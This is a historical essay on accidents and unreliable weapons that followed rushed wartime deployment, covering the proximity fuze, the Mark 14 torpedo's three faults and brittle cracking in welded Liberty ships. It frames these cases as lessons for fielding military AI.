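# Accidents and unreliable weapons from rushed wartime deployment, 1941 to 2026, and what they suggest about AI

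## How to tell whether hurry caused a failure

Armed forces at war, or in fear of one, often put equipment into use before anyone has finished testing it. Since 1941 people have blamed this habit for many accidents and failures, including torpedoes that did not explode, welded cargo ships that broke in two, missiles that fell apart in flight, and air defence batteries that shot down friendly aircraft. Since 2023 some armies have also been quick to use AI to help choose targets. When danger leads people to field a technology early, what harm comes from the lost caution, and does the answer also apply to AI?

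The question is pressing now because military AI may spread quickly even where mistakes are dangerous. In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI to spread slowly wherever mistakes are dangerous, but they leave military AI out of their forecast. In *Military AI as ‘Abnormal’ Technology* (2026), the West Point law professor Scott Sullivan argues that war is the exception, because armies fear falling behind an enemy, work in secret and pass much of the harm from their errors on to others.

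### Terms

Rushed deployment means putting equipment into use after skipping normal, available tests because time is short. Haste did not cause an accident if no test known at the time would have revealed the fault, or if the military skipped the test to save money.

Reliability is the probability that a device does what it is meant to do, for a stated time under stated conditions. A torpedo that stays on course and explodes on seven shots out of ten has a reliability of 0.7 for that kind of shot, and perhaps much lower in colder water. *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), from the US standards agency NIST, applies nearly the same definition to AI systems.

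Safety is freedom from unintended harm, which is different from reliability. A weapon can be unreliable but safe, like a dud shell, or reliable but unsafe, like a missile that flies exactly where its operator sends it and hits a friendly aircraft. In a column for Communications of the ACM, the safety engineer Nancy Leveson gives the example of a gun that is equally reliable whether someone fires it in an empty desert or a crowded shopping mall. She adds that in almost every accident she has examined, a risk calculation had shown beforehand that the accident would not happen. Such calculations mostly add up the chances that parts will break, but a system can do harm even when all its parts work.

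A latent defect is a fault in a design or product that shows only under conditions the tests did not include. Narayanan and Kapoor describe one in the company Epic's tool for warning hospitals of sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. One of the tool's inputs was whether a doctor had prescribed antibiotics for sepsis. The validation data contained that information, so the tool looked accurate, but on a ward the prescription comes only after somebody has spotted the illness. In hospitals the tool missed two thirds of the cases.

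In laboratory testing, engineers try a device under conditions they control, for example by spinning a fuze switch on a bench. In operational testing, ordinary users try it in conditions like those of real use, as when a warship's crew fires at a moving target. A law passed by Congress and published on GovInfo defines operational testing as a field test under realistic combat conditions to find out whether a weapon suits "typical military users".

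A non-combat loss is the loss of people or equipment to accident or breakdown rather than enemy action, such as a bomber that crashes on a training flight. These losses are large even without hurry. According to USAFacts' *How many people have died in the US military, and how?*, hostile action has caused less than 10% of US military deaths since 1980, while accidents, including car crashes, killed 29,948 service members between 1980 and May 2026. A high accident toll is therefore evidence of haste only if it exceeds the toll in ordinary times.

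### Five questions for each case

1. Which tests did people skip? Sometimes a service holds the test and leaves out the part that matters. In 1988 the US cruiser Vincennes, which carried an automated combat system called Aegis, shot down an Iranian airliner. The Navy had tested Aegis at sea, but on ranges where threats could come only from a predictable area, and crews could often tell when the next one was due, as Ding (2024), in *Machine Failing*, a study of software in military accidents, recounts.

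2. Why did they skip them? Urgency, thrift, secrecy and plain ignorance can all leave the same gap in a test record. Nor does pressure to meet a date always come from the enemy. Glass (1988), in *Concurrent Weapons Development and Production*, a study for the Congressional Budget Office, lists managers who want to see their weapon delivered before they leave the job, and contractors who want the government to commit production money sooner. Ignorance is the hardest motive to separate from haste. Leveson points out that nobody can test software exhaustively, and that testing can show only whether a program meets its requirements. If the requirements are wrong, another year of the same tests would not help.

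3. How did the fault come to light? A planned trial, a complaint from users and a fatal accident can all reveal the same defect, at very different prices. The interval between the first report and the repair also matters, since a service that ignores reports for a year has a problem that more testing before deployment might not have cured.

4. Whom did the service blame? Military boards of inquiry usually consist of operators who would rather not implicate senior procurement officials, according to Ding, and so they tend to leave the design process alone. When a board finds that the crew erred, it has seldom shown that the design was sound.

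5. What would a delay have cost? Soldiers who do without a new weapon fight with an older one or with none, and the enemy does not wait. The deaths that a defect caused are one side of an account, and the other side consists of events that never happened.

The later sections answer these questions in the course of each story and do not work down the list.

### Why the famous failures are a poor sample

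Historians write books about weapons that failed their crews, but at most a paragraph about equipment that went into service just as fast and worked. The best-known cases are therefore not a random sample of all the equipment rushed into service over the past 85 years, and counting them cannot show how dangerous haste is.

To tell whether hurry caused failures, one needs to compare the failure rate among rushed weapons with the rate among the rest. A list of failures doesn't give either rate. It gives only the share of failures that were rushed, which may be high simply because rushing is common. Glass surveyed 31 major American weapons programmes and found 13 of them "highly concurrent", meaning that the Pentagon had planned a large overlap between development and production. If the overlap did no harm, about 42% of the programmes on any list of failures should still be highly concurrent.

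Glass then ran a fairer test on 14 weapons from the 1970s. For each, he measured the share of initial operational testing that the Pentagon had planned to finish after approving production. He compared that share with the growth in the weapon's unit cost and the delay in the date it first became usable.

| Weapons | Average share of testing left until after production approval | Unit cost as a share of the original plan | Delay as a share of planned programme length |
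|---|---|---|---|
| High overlap (4) | 79% | 288% | 49% |
| Medium overlap (5) | 45% | 233% | 71% |
| Low overlap (5) | 15% | 193% | 59% |

The programmes with the most overlap slipped least on average. Across all 14 weapons, overlap explained only a couple of percent of the variation in delay and about 14% of the variation in cost growth. The cost figure corresponds to a correlation of roughly 0.37, which chance can easily produce among 14 weapons. The CH-53 helicopter and the F/A-18 aircraft had no overlap, yet the CH-53 was later, relative to its schedule, than any other weapon in the set.

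This is better evidence than a list of disasters, but it also has a selection problem. Glass included only weapons that the services produced and deployed. That excluded the Army's DIVAD anti-aircraft gun, which went into production well before its tests were complete and which the Pentagon cancelled in 1985 after buying 146. He also judged programs by cost and schedule, which don't show whether a weapon was dangerous to its crew.

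Two years later, *Weapon Systems* (1990), a report by Congress's audit agency, the GAO, argued the opposite. It cited earlier GAO reports on weapons that had gone into production before critical tests and then had not performed as intended. It concluded that the Pentagon should wait for test results, and that recent changes in the security environment allowed it to. These examples prove that the harm occurs but not how often, because the report did not compare them with programmes that had taken the same risk and succeeded. Glass names several, including the Polaris, Minuteman and Pershing I missiles. The Army approved Pershing I for production more than two years before field testing began, and the missile met its most important goals without serious delay or extra cost.

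### A hurried weapon that worked

One wartime example is the proximity fuze, which an American team under the physicist Merle Tuve began developing in August 1940. Anti-aircraft gunners had to guess how long a shell would take to reach an aircraft and set its fuze to burst at that moment, and they mostly missed. Tuve's team wanted a fuze that would sense the target itself. Johns Hopkins APL's *APL and the VT Fuze* (1962) explains that each shell carried a small radio transmitter and receiver. Waves reflected from the aircraft mixed with the outgoing signal, and at about 70 feet the combined signal became strong enough to trip an electrical switch and set off the charge.

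The fuze worked in 52% of trials by January 1942, according to the naval reference site NavWeaps, when the Navy's Bureau of Ordnance ordered it into production. Testers had not yet fired it at anything like an aircraft. They had been shooting over water, which triggered the fuze as the shell came down. In April they first used a full-sized aircraft target, hung from a balloon. In August the cruiser USS Cleveland fired at remote-controlled target planes and destroyed all three on the first day, with four shells by one account and five by another. On 5 January 1943, less than two and a half years after the project began, the fuze brought down a Japanese aircraft in the Solomon Islands.

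The team hurried some parts of the work but not others. It tolerated a fuze that failed almost half the time, since a failure wasted only one shell, but it allowed no more than one shell in a million to burst in the gun. A mercury switch kept the firing circuit shorted until the shell's spin in flight had drained the mercury away, and inspectors spun samples of these switches every day. In October 1942, when production was running at 500 fuzes a day, the Navy flew a tenth of each day's output back across the country for test firing. The programme set aside two million vacuum tubes from one supplier because their quality varied. The failure rate fell as people found and fixed faults, which engineers call reliability growth.

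The Allied chiefs deliberately delayed some use of the fuze. They kept it away from places where an enemy might recover a dud, and they held it out of the Atlantic and Mediterranean for about six months, partly for secrecy and partly to allow time to correct any defects the Pacific fleet found.

The fuze may not count as a rushed deployment. The production order came early by any ordinary standard, but the shells reached the fleet only after the drone trials, so strictly speaking the Navy did not skip the decisive test. It ran the test while the factories were working and accepted the risk of scrapping what they had made. The story also comes mainly from the laboratory that built the fuze, which had no reason to dwell on its problems. Even so, a study of haste that collected only accidents would miss the fuze.

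### Knowing how it ended

People usually call a programme rushed after they have learned how it turned out. Suppose the first shells had burst in the guns of USS Helena, the cruiser that had the January 1943 success. A board of inquiry would have found that the order to mass-produce the device was given when it worked about half the time, three months before its first trial against an aircraft shape, and would surely have called the order reckless. Because the shells worked, the decision is remembered as bold. A naval historian writing for Johns Hopkins APL credits Admiral G. F. Hussey with going "out on a limb to the tune of $85 million" for the first production contract.

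Psychologists call the distortion hindsight bias. In an experiment in *Pragmatic, constructive, and reconstructive memory influences on the hindsight bias*, participants put the probability of the actual outcome at about 61% when told to judge in hindsight and about 50% when told to judge in foresight. The bias does not always take the same form. In *Older and younger adults’ hindsight bias after positive and negative outcomes*, people who learned an outcome remembered their earlier expectations as closer to it than they had been, yet rated the outcome as less foreseeable and less inevitable than they had before. The finding about memory is a bigger problem for the history of weapons, because much of the evidence of early warnings comes from officers and engineers who recalled them after the accident.

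Evidence gathered before an accident, when it exists, does not have this weakness. Ding relies on such evidence in the Vincennes case. Congress's auditors published their report on shortcomings in the Aegis tests three weeks after the cruiser shot down the airliner, but they had done their interviews between September 1987 and March 1988, months before it. They had also examined five other systems, so they had not singled out Aegis.

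## The Mark 14 torpedo, 1922 to 1943

In January 1942 the Navy's Bureau of Ordnance, which designed and supplied its weapons, ordered the proximity fuze into production. That same month it sent a team to Pearl Harbor to find out why its newest submarine torpedo, the Mark 14, kept failing. The team blamed the submarine crews, but the torpedo had three separate faults, which the Navy took 21 months of war to find and repair. The Navy had never tested the Mark 14 realistically before the war, though it had plenty of time to do so in the 1920s and 1930s.

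### How the torpedo should have worked

*The Great Torpedo Scandal*, written by a former commander of the US submarine force for the Council of American Ambassadors, calls the Mark 14 "a small robot submarine". Compressed air pushed it out of the tube, steam drove its turbines and a gyroscope steered it. It could run 4,500 yards at 46 knots. A slower setting doubled the range, but crews rarely used it because it gave the target time to turn away.

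Before firing, the captain chose a depth. Water pressure rises with depth, so a sensor in the torpedo compared the outside pressure with the pressure expected at that depth, and a mechanism moved the horizontal rudders to correct any difference.

The Mark 6 exploder could set off the warhead in two ways. The first was magnetic. A steel ship distorts the earth's magnetic field around it, and as the torpedo passed through the distortion, the changing field induced a voltage in a coil. Electronics amplified the voltage and released a firing pin. The designers wanted the torpedo to explode beneath the keel because navies had armoured the sides of their warships but not the bottoms. Water also confines a blast in every direction except up, so an explosion under a ship can break its keel.

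The second way to set off the torpedo was by contact with a hull. The jolt dislodged a heavy ring, which released the same firing pin. Either way, the pin struck a small cap, which set off a detonator, then a booster charge, then about a quarter of a ton of TNT.

### Two shots in 1926

The Bureau began the magnetic exploder project in June 1922 at its torpedo station in Newport, Rhode Island. In May 1926, Newport engineers fired two torpedoes at the hulk of an old submarine, L-8. One ran underneath without exploding and the other blew the hulk in two, according to WW2DB's *Mark XIV Torpedo*. The *Torpedoes* chapter of the Bureau's official history, on ibiblio, describes only the success and credits it to the first shot. The Naval Submarine League's *A New Perspective* includes photographs of both shots.

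After two shots, one of them successful, the Navy did not fire another live torpedo with a magnetic exploder at a target before the war. That result is almost no evidence of reliability, since at the usual 95% confidence level it fits any true rate between about 1% and 99%. *A New Perspective*, which partly defends the Bureau, notes that the Bureau later asked for only a 50% success rate before putting the proximity fuze into production. But the fuze's rate was measured over many more than two shots.

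Money was one reason for stopping at two live shots. A torpedo cost about $10,000 and Newport's research budget was about $50,000 a year, according to the Naval Undersea Museum, so each live shot would have used up a fifth of it. For practice, crews fired torpedoes with a water-filled exercise head, which emptied at the end of the run so that the torpedo floated and could be reused. They set these torpedoes to pass under the target ship to avoid damaging either. The firings tested aim, and according to one Naval Submarine League writer, nobody knew or cared how deep the torpedoes ran.

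Secrecy was the other reason. The Bureau gave the fleet a dummy exploder, identical except for the magnetic part, and did not issue the real one until the summer of 1941. Even then, only captains and torpedo officers could learn how it worked.

One warning came in 1938, when half the torpedoes in a destroyer exercise off California failed to work properly, and many came up from 90 feet of water with mud on their heads. The Bureau's investigator paid more attention to signs of poor maintenance than to the mud. In 1939 Newport itself reported that exploders were going off early for no known reason. A visiting physicist found four causes in about a week and told the Bureau that the station's engineers were not using proper tests. The Bureau ordered changes, but these were also inadequate.

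### The first fault: it ran too deep

On 14 December 1941, a week after Pearl Harbor, submarine captains began reporting torpedoes running under their targets. In the first weeks of the defence of Luzon, in the Philippines, submarines fired at least 96 Mark 14s in 45 attacks and sank three ships (Matthews, *Mark XIV Torpedo Case Study*, Naval Postgraduate School, 2011).

One of the two causes of the depth error was weight. The Bureau had raised the explosive charge from 507 to 668 pounds without making the exercise heads heavier to match, so a torpedo that Newport had adjusted with an exercise head ran deeper with a real warhead.

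The other cause was the position of the pressure sensor. Professor F. J. Milford explains the physics in a 1996 history for the Naval Submarine League. Water piles up against the nose of a moving torpedo and raises the pressure there by the equivalent of v²/2g in depth of water, where v is the speed and g the acceleration due to gravity. At 45 knots that is nearly 90 feet. Further back, the water speeds up as it flows around the body, and the pressure falls below that of still water at the same depth. It falls again along the tapering tail, where the sensor's opening was. The mechanism therefore reacted as if the torpedo were too shallow, and steered it down. If the pressure at the opening was too low by a tenth of the excess at the nose, the torpedo ran almost nine feet too deep. The error grows with the square of the speed, so it was nearly twice as large at 46 knots as at 33.

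Newport missed this because its depth recorder also worked by water pressure. The recorder sat in the exercise head, at a spot where the pressure was low by almost the same amount, so both instruments had nearly the same error. Checks in a tank of still water also missed the error, because it occurs only when water is flowing past. Newport sometimes fired torpedoes through nets, which showed their true depth, but when the nets and the recorder gave different depths, the engineers believed the recorder.

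The Bureau admitted the fault in stages. Newport's tests in October 1941 measured an error of four feet, but Newport did not tell the submarine commands. The Bureau's chief, Rear Admiral William Blandy, gave the four-foot figure to the submarine commander at Pearl Harbor in a letter of 30 March 1942, and the rest of the force learned it from a circular of 29 April. The Bureau attributed the error to weight alone. It had also advised captains to set torpedoes to run ten feet below the enemy's keel, so a torpedo with the full error passed about 20 feet below. At that distance the magnetic exploder often did not react, and an explosion did little damage.

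Rear Admiral Charles Lockwood, the new submarine commander in western Australia, decided to measure the error himself. On 20 June 1942 USS Skipjack fired a torpedo set for 10 feet at a fishing net 850 yards away, and it cut the net at 25 feet. The next day two more ran 8 and 11 feet too deep, according to HistoryNet. The Bureau replied that Lockwood's men had not balanced the torpedoes correctly, so in July USS Saury fired four more, also set for 10 feet. One missed the net and three went through it at 21 feet. Admiral Ernest King, the head of the Navy, then ordered the Bureau to look again, and on 1 August 1942 it told the fleet that the Mark 14 ran ten feet too deep. Captains allowed for the error in their settings until the Bureau moved the sensor's opening to a compartment amidships, where the pressure was close to the true value.

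### The second fault: it exploded early or not at all

Torpedoes at the right depth soon began to explode before they reached the target. The magnetic exploder reacted to how quickly the horizontal part of the magnetic field changed. At Newport the earth's field points downward at about 60 degrees, and a ship causes the sharpest change almost directly under its keel. Closer to the magnetic equator the field lies flatter, and the sharpest change is weaker and further from the keel. An exploder that worked off Rhode Island could therefore go off too soon, or not at all, in the western Pacific. The British and German navies had the same trouble with their magnetic exploders and gave them up fairly quickly.

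Captains had also begun to set their torpedoes shallower, and these entered the ship's magnetic field from the side. Some exploded about 50 feet short of the hull. This looked like a perfect hit through a periscope, so the captains and the Bureau disagreed about how often it happened. Captains thought about 10% of their torpedoes exploded early, while the Bureau, using their combat reports, put it at no more than 2%. On 9 April 1943, USS Tunny fired all ten of its tubes at three Japanese aircraft carriers from close range. *Torpedo Versus Torpedo*, a Navy history (Cox, 2017), recounts that seven of the torpedoes would have hit, but they exploded early and did only light damage to one carrier. Intercepted Japanese radio messages also mentioned early explosions, and Lockwood, by then at Pearl Harbor, used them to make his case.

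Admiral Chester Nimitz ordered his submarines to switch off the magnetic feature of their torpedo exploders on 24 June 1943. (The Bureau's history gives 24 July, but most accounts agree on June.) The order did not cover the submarines based in Australia. Their commander, Rear Admiral Ralph Christie, had led the team that designed the exploder, and he feared that if he gave up the magnetic feature, the Navy would never use it again. He kept it in use until superiors overruled him, some time between November 1943 and the spring of 1944.

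### The third fault: the firing pin jammed

Without the magnetic feature, every torpedo depended on the contact mechanism. On 24 July 1943 Lieutenant Commander Lawrence Daspit of USS Tinosa attacked a very large Japanese tanker, the Tonan Maru No. 3. His first two groups of torpedoes crippled it. He then fired at the motionless ship one torpedo at a time and heard them hit without exploding. According to the wartime chronology at Pacific Wrecks, he fired 15 in all, of which 13 hit and two exploded, leaving 11 duds. Defense Media Network's *The Mark 14 Torpedo Scandal* gives the same number of duds, though the Bureau's history counts only 12 claimed hits. Daspit saved one torpedo to take home. The Japanese towed the tanker to their base at Truk and used it to store oil.

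Technicians at Pearl Harbor found nothing wrong with the torpedo Daspit had saved, so Lockwood ordered another experiment. On 31 August USS Muskallunge fired three torpedoes at an underwater cliff on the Hawaiian island of Kahoolawe. Two exploded and the third did not. (The former submarine commander remembers two shots and one dud.) Commander Charles Momsen dived to the live warhead and rigged a line to it, and the technicians took it apart. The mechanism had released the firing pin, but the pin had not struck the cap hard enough.

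In older exploders the firing pin moved along the length of the torpedo, so a harder impact drove it harder into the cap. In the Mark 6 it moved across the torpedo, between guides, with only a spring to push it. When the torpedo hit a ship and stopped, the pin's momentum pressed it against the guides, and the friction slowed it. Sometimes the force bent the guides and the pin missed the cap. An earlier exploder with the same contact mechanism had worked well in a 33.5-knot torpedo. The forces rise roughly with the square of the speed, so at the Mark 14's 46.3 knots they were about 1.9 times as large. Newport had strengthened the spring in the late 1930s, but later increases in speed cancelled the gain. Square hits produced the largest forces, so the best-aimed shots were the most likely to be duds.

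The Pearl Harbor men then tested the mechanism without a submarine by filling warheads with concrete, fitting them with live exploders and dropping them from 90 feet onto a steel plate. Seven of the first ten failed. When the men tilted the plate to imitate a glancing blow, the exploders worked every time. The Bureau's history gives the height as 900 feet, which must be a mistake. An object dropped from 90 feet lands at about 45 knots, almost exactly the torpedo's speed, but one dropped from 900 feet would land at more than 140.

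The remedy was a lighter firing pin, which put less pressure on its guides. USS Barb left Pearl Harbor on 30 September 1943 with 20 modified torpedoes, and by the middle of October every boat at Pearl Harbor had them. The Bureau had meanwhile fired torpedoes at armour plates in Chesapeake Bay and reached the same diagnosis. It preferred a stronger spring but eventually adopted both changes. The historian Clay Blair later wrote that the submariners had found and fixed every defect over the Bureau's stubborn opposition. Milford thinks submariners overstated their part, and credits the Bureau with acting quickly once somebody identified the third fault.

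### Why each fault hid the next

A well-aimed torpedo meant to explode against the hull must run at the right depth, not explode early, and have a working firing pin. This example uses 0.4 for the chance of the right depth, which is an invented figure, 0.9 for the chance of no early explosion, from the captains' estimate, and 0.3 for the chance that the pin works, from the first ten drop tests. The torpedo then succeeds with probability 0.4 × 0.9 × 0.3, or about 0.11.

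| What happens to 100 well-aimed torpedoes | All three faults | Depth corrected | Magnetic feature also off | Firing pin also fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pass under the target | 60 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Explode early | 4 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Hit but do not explode | 25 | 63 | 70 | 0 |
| Explode against the hull | 11 | 27 | 30 | 100 |

Correcting the depth more than doubles the successes in this example, but it also raises the number of duds from 25 to 63. A captain who noticed only the duds would think the exploder had got worse. After two of the three repairs, 70 shots in 100 still fail, so anyone who had promised that the first or second repair would solve the problem would have been wrong. The real figures were messier because glancing hits often exploded, and some torpedoes that ran too deep to hit the hull still did damage by setting off the magnetic exploder under the keel.

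Combat could reveal the faults only in this order, because a torpedo that passes under a ship shows nothing about its firing pin. Testing the parts separately avoids this problem, so Newport could have found the third fault first by dropping a warhead from a crane in 1935.

### The Bureau and the captains

Lieutenant Commander Walker, a torpedo expert, led the team that went to Pearl Harbor in January 1942. A staff officer there recalled that during a drill Walker secretly turned a torpedo's gyroscope backwards to see whether the crew would notice, and they did. Walker found no fault in their procedures, the officer said, but his report still blamed the crews. The Bureau repeated that the torpedoes ran at their set depth.

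*Run Silent Run Deep faulty ordnance* (Ohio Center for the Book, 2019) quotes Edward Beach, a submarine officer and later a novelist, as saying that failures were blamed "without exception" on captains, fire-control parties and the men who overhauled the torpedoes. Submariners joked that the Bureau defined a dud as "a skipper's alibi to explain his miss". The Navy relieved a number of captains of command for supposed incompetence or timidity. Cox accepts that some deserved it but adds that the torpedoes had not helped them. Users were also blamed for failures in later cases in this history.

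The Bureau had some evidence for its position. Some captains reported hits with more than 60% of their torpedoes, while others with the same equipment in the same waters reported fewer than 10%. A report from Pearl Harbor in mid-1943 listed over 600 hits and only nine contact failures among more than 1,800 torpedoes. But these figures came from captains who could mistake an early explosion for a hit. The submarine commands believed they had sunk 211 ships in 1942, but Japanese records examined after the war reduced the number to 109.

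Discipline made the evidence less reliable, because the Bureau's analysts were judging the exploder partly from reports by men who had secretly turned it off. The captain of USS Sargo got into considerable trouble for switching off the magnetic exploders on his own initiative during his first war patrol. According to NavWeaps, others learned to do it once they were out of sight of land, and some then exaggerated the size of their targets in their reports to explain why they had fired more than one torpedo.

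By 1943 Lockwood and the Bureau of Ordnance were quarrelling openly. Lockwood told a conference of submarine officers in Washington that if the Bureau could not supply torpedoes that worked, the Bureau of Ships should design a boat hook "with which we can rip the plates off a target's side". Blandy accused him of trying to discredit the Bureau of Ordnance. But Blandy later wrote to the Newport station that much of the testing "could and should have been accomplished years ago", and that the failure to do it discredited both the station and the Bureau. He added that the Navy would no longer adopt any torpedo device without testing it in conditions as close as possible to battle. Some later writers date this letter to early 1944, but its reference to "more than a year and a half of war" fits the second half of 1943 better.

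*Damn the torpedoes*, a history of the affair from Montana State University, draws on the sociology of science to argue that the Bureau's denial was inevitable. The German case partly supports this. Germany's torpedoes had nearly the same faults, and its shore establishment gave many of the same answers. But Grand Admiral Erich Raeder ordered a court martial, which convicted four senior officers. Denial may well be the usual first response of people who have spent years on a secret device, but how long it lasts depends on whether a superior can overrule them.

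### What hurry contributed

In the 15 years between the shots at L-8 and Pearl Harbor, the Bureau skipped realistic tests to save money and keep a secret. The three faults therefore did not result from rushed deployment.

Thrift does not fully explain the undetected defects either, because the tests that could have revealed them were inexpensive. A net trial uses a recoverable exercise torpedo, and a drop test needs a crane and some concrete. Milford puts more weight on Newport's isolation. From 1923 the station had a monopoly on developing and building American torpedoes, which New England politicians defended to protect jobs, and few outsiders saw its designs. Secrecy did not require this isolation. The Navy's early radar was also secret, but in 1937 its developers told the Army and Bell Laboratories everything they knew.

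Time pressure mattered after the war began, mainly because torpedoes were scarce. In 1937 Newport had built fewer than two Mark 14s a day, and in the first weeks of war the Navy lost 233 torpedoes when it abandoned its base at Cavite in the Philippines. The Bureau therefore told the fleet not to use torpedoes for tests, and captains had orders to rely on the magnetic exploder so that one torpedo would be enough for each target. Both orders made the faults last longer, and skipping tests saved neither torpedoes nor time. Lockwood's first net trials had used three torpedoes, while by 1 August 1942 submarines had fired more than 800 Mark 14s in combat, most of them set to the wrong depth.

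The Navy could not have held the Mark 14 back until it was ready, because the alternative, the Mark 10 from the First World War, was slower, had a shorter range and also ran four feet too deep. Despite faulty torpedoes, American submarines had sunk 1.4 million tons of Japanese merchant shipping by August 1943. The Navy needed to test the Mark 14 while using it, and Lockwood's trials showed that this was possible.

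Nobody knows how many people died because of the faults. The faults made the torpedoes unreliable, but most did no direct harm to the crews. The danger came afterwards, when an early explosion or the clang of a dud alerted the enemy to the submarine. The former submarine commander thinks that early explosions probably contributed to the loss of one or two American boats. The faults did more harm, which nobody has measured, to the soldiers and sailors who later faced troops and supplies from ships that the torpedoes had failed to sink.

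## Cracking in Liberty ships and other welded ships, 1941 to 1947

Wartime shipbuilding is a better test of the effects of hurry than the Mark 14, whose faults dated from peacetime, when the Navy had years to find them. American yards took up a new way of building ships and used it on thousands of them almost at once. By July 1942 the enemy had sunk American merchant ships faster than the yards could replace them, according to *Investigation of the National Defense Program* (1944), by the Senate committee known as the Truman Committee after its chairman, Harry Truman.

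The yards mainly built Liberty ships, slow cargo ships that each carried about 10,800 tons. The Maritime Commission, which ordered the ships, adapted a British steamer design that was at least 25 years old, mainly because the plans already existed and the old-fashioned engines did not use turbines, which warships needed. The biggest change was to weld the hull instead of riveting it. The first Liberty ship took 244 days to build, but by June 1943 the average was a little over 50 days. Many of the welded ships cracked, and a few broke in two.

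### What welding changed

To rivet a hull, workers overlap the edges of the steel plates and fasten them with metal pins. To weld it, they melt the edges together. Welding saves the weight of the overlaps and avoids the need to supply every yard with compressed-air tools. It also let workers build large sections on the ground, at a convenient angle, and lift them onto the hull by crane. Peter Thompson's *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Learn?* (1997) puts the welded joints in each Liberty ship at almost 600,000 feet, or about 110 miles.

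Riveted ships had cracked too. The Truman Committee listed several, including the liners Leviathan and Majestic, whose deck plating had failed by 1930. But the committee compared a riveted hull to a patchwork quilt, in which a crack in one plate stops at that plate's edge. Welding joins the plates into one piece of metal, so a crack can run from plate to plate and all the way around the ship.

Some engineers also thought a riveted hull withstood heavy seas better because it flexed slightly. British investigators checked this by comparing a welded ship with a riveted sister ship in still water, and by sending a ship through storms. The stresses hardly differed, according to Sinclair (2008), in *US built merchant ship structural failures*, an online summary of a chapter by the writer Peter Elphick. Riveting helped because it kept the plates separate.

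### Why cold steel snaps

Warm steel usually stretches before it breaks. The stretching blunts the tip of a crack and uses up energy, so the crack tends to stop. In a brittle fracture, the iron crystals ahead of the crack split before they can stretch. This takes little energy, so the crack can cross a ship almost instantly. The same plate can behave either way depending on its temperature, and as it cools, poor plate can start to become brittle well above freezing.

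Whether a crack runs depends on its length, the stress in the plate and the toughness of the steel. For a crack through a wide, evenly stretched plate, engineers use the formula K = σ√(πa), where σ is the stress, a is half the crack's length, and K measures how intense the stress is around the crack's tip. The crack runs when K reaches the steel's fracture toughness.

Suppose the stress is 150 megapascals (MPa), equivalent to hanging about 15 kilograms from every square millimetre of steel, and the toughness on a warm day is 150 MPa√m. Then √(πa) must equal 1, so a is 1/π metres, or about 32 cm. The crack must be 64 cm long before it runs, and somebody may well have seen it by then. If cold reduces the toughness to 40 MPa√m, then πa = (40/150)², and a is only about 2 cm. A crack just under 5 cm long will now run, and it could easily hide in a bad weld. The toughness has fallen to about a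 quarter of its warm value, but the critical length has fallen to a fourteenth because it depends on the square of the toughness. K increases as the crack grows, so the crack keeps going until it meets an edge, tougher steel or a region of lower stress.

The Capitan, a wartime tanker, broke in two in December 1948 while being towed from Savannah to Baltimore. Williams and Meyerson (1949), in *Investigation of Fracture in the T1 Tanker Capitan*, found that something, perhaps a mooring post, had bumped a steel bar along the top of the ship's side and left small cracks in it. Rust inside the cracks showed that they were old. The ship broke in rough seas, on a day when the air temperature fell from 20.5°C at noon to about 1°C at midnight. The cold made the steel less tough. It also made the exposed bar shrink while 26°C water kept the hull below it warm, which put the bar under more tension.

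The shape of a ship matters as well, because stress concentrates at the corners of any opening in a deck, especially sharp ones. The Liberty ship's hatches had square corners. The Truman Committee singled out the No. 3 hatch, in the middle of the ship, as a place where the deck tended to tear. Sometimes a welded seam met the corner, so any flaw in the weld there lay where the stress was highest.

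### The Schenectady and the Board of Investigation

The first warning came on a cold morning in February 1942, when a welder watched cracks spread through the Ocean Justice, one of 60 cargo ships American yards were building for Britain. Repairs delayed the launch by two months. By 12 January 1943, about a dozen ships had cracked badly.

Four days later the tanker Schenectady was docked at the Kaiser company's yard in Portland, Oregon, shortly after finishing her sea trials. She was a T2 tanker, though many accounts call her a Liberty ship. TWI's *Schenectady T2 tanker* gives the air temperature as about −3°C, with light wind and still water. At 11 p.m., with a noise audible a mile away, the deck and sides split just behind the bridge. Only the bottom plating held, and the ship folded over it until her middle rose clear of the water and her ends settled on the riverbed.

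Engineers calculated that the stress in the deck had been only 68 MPa. A plain plate with a toughness of 40 MPa√m could tolerate a crack about 22 cm long under that stress. But the fracture had started at a defective weld, in a place where the design concentrated the stress. If the stress there reached 150 MPa, a crack of less than 5 cm would have been enough to cause the fracture, even if the ship was not overloaded.

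On 29 March the Esso Manhattan, another T2 tanker, broke in two in moderate seas at the entrance to New York harbour while the crews of two naval airships photographed it. This crack had also started at a defective weld.

On 20 April 1943 the Secretary of the Navy set up a Board of Investigation. Its members came from the Navy, the Coast Guard, the Maritime Commission and the American Bureau of Shipping, a private body that inspects and classifies ships. In a survey soon afterwards, ships' captains reported more than 100 cracks, 28 of them in the most serious class.

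People first blamed the welders, particularly those at the Kaiser yards, because most of the early cases came from there. The Board did find bad practice. Weld metal shrinks as it cools, and if workers join plates in the wrong order, the shrinking metal pulls against plates that can no longer move, leaving "locked-in" stress in the hull. In June 1944 the Board wrote that early in the war the yards had generally ignored planned welding sequences "wherever they appeared to interfere with rapid production". It added that the yards had improved considerably since January 1943.

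The remedies came in stages. On 12 August 1943 the yards received orders to round the corners of the hatches. A crack arrestor followed in February 1944. Workers cut a long slot in the plating and fastened a strap over it, usually with rivets. A running crack would stop at the slot, while the strap carried the load. According to Sinclair, about 1,000 Liberty ships already in service received these straps. The committee that later took over research on ship fractures told the Capitan's owners that arrestors were "only a defensive solution". The underlying cure was better steel, but according to Kobayashi's *Brittle fracture of Liberty Ships*, American mills did not begin to make steel specially suited to welded ships until after the war.

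### Constance Tipper and the steel

Investigators found that steel from the Schenectady passed all the standard tests. Those tests were misleading because a small sample can stretch normally while a large structure made of the same steel snaps. Nobody reproduced the ships' cracks in a laboratory until 1944.

In Britain, John Baker, the head of engineering at Cambridge, brought in the metallurgist Constance Tipper as his technical expert, according to the University of Cambridge's *Constance Tipper*. She showed that the steel itself was at fault, and that it became brittle below a critical temperature. She also devised a test, using a plate with notches in its edges, that could predict whether a steel would be brittle at the temperatures a ship would meet. Imperial College London's *Who was Constance Tipper?* notes that engineers still use the test.

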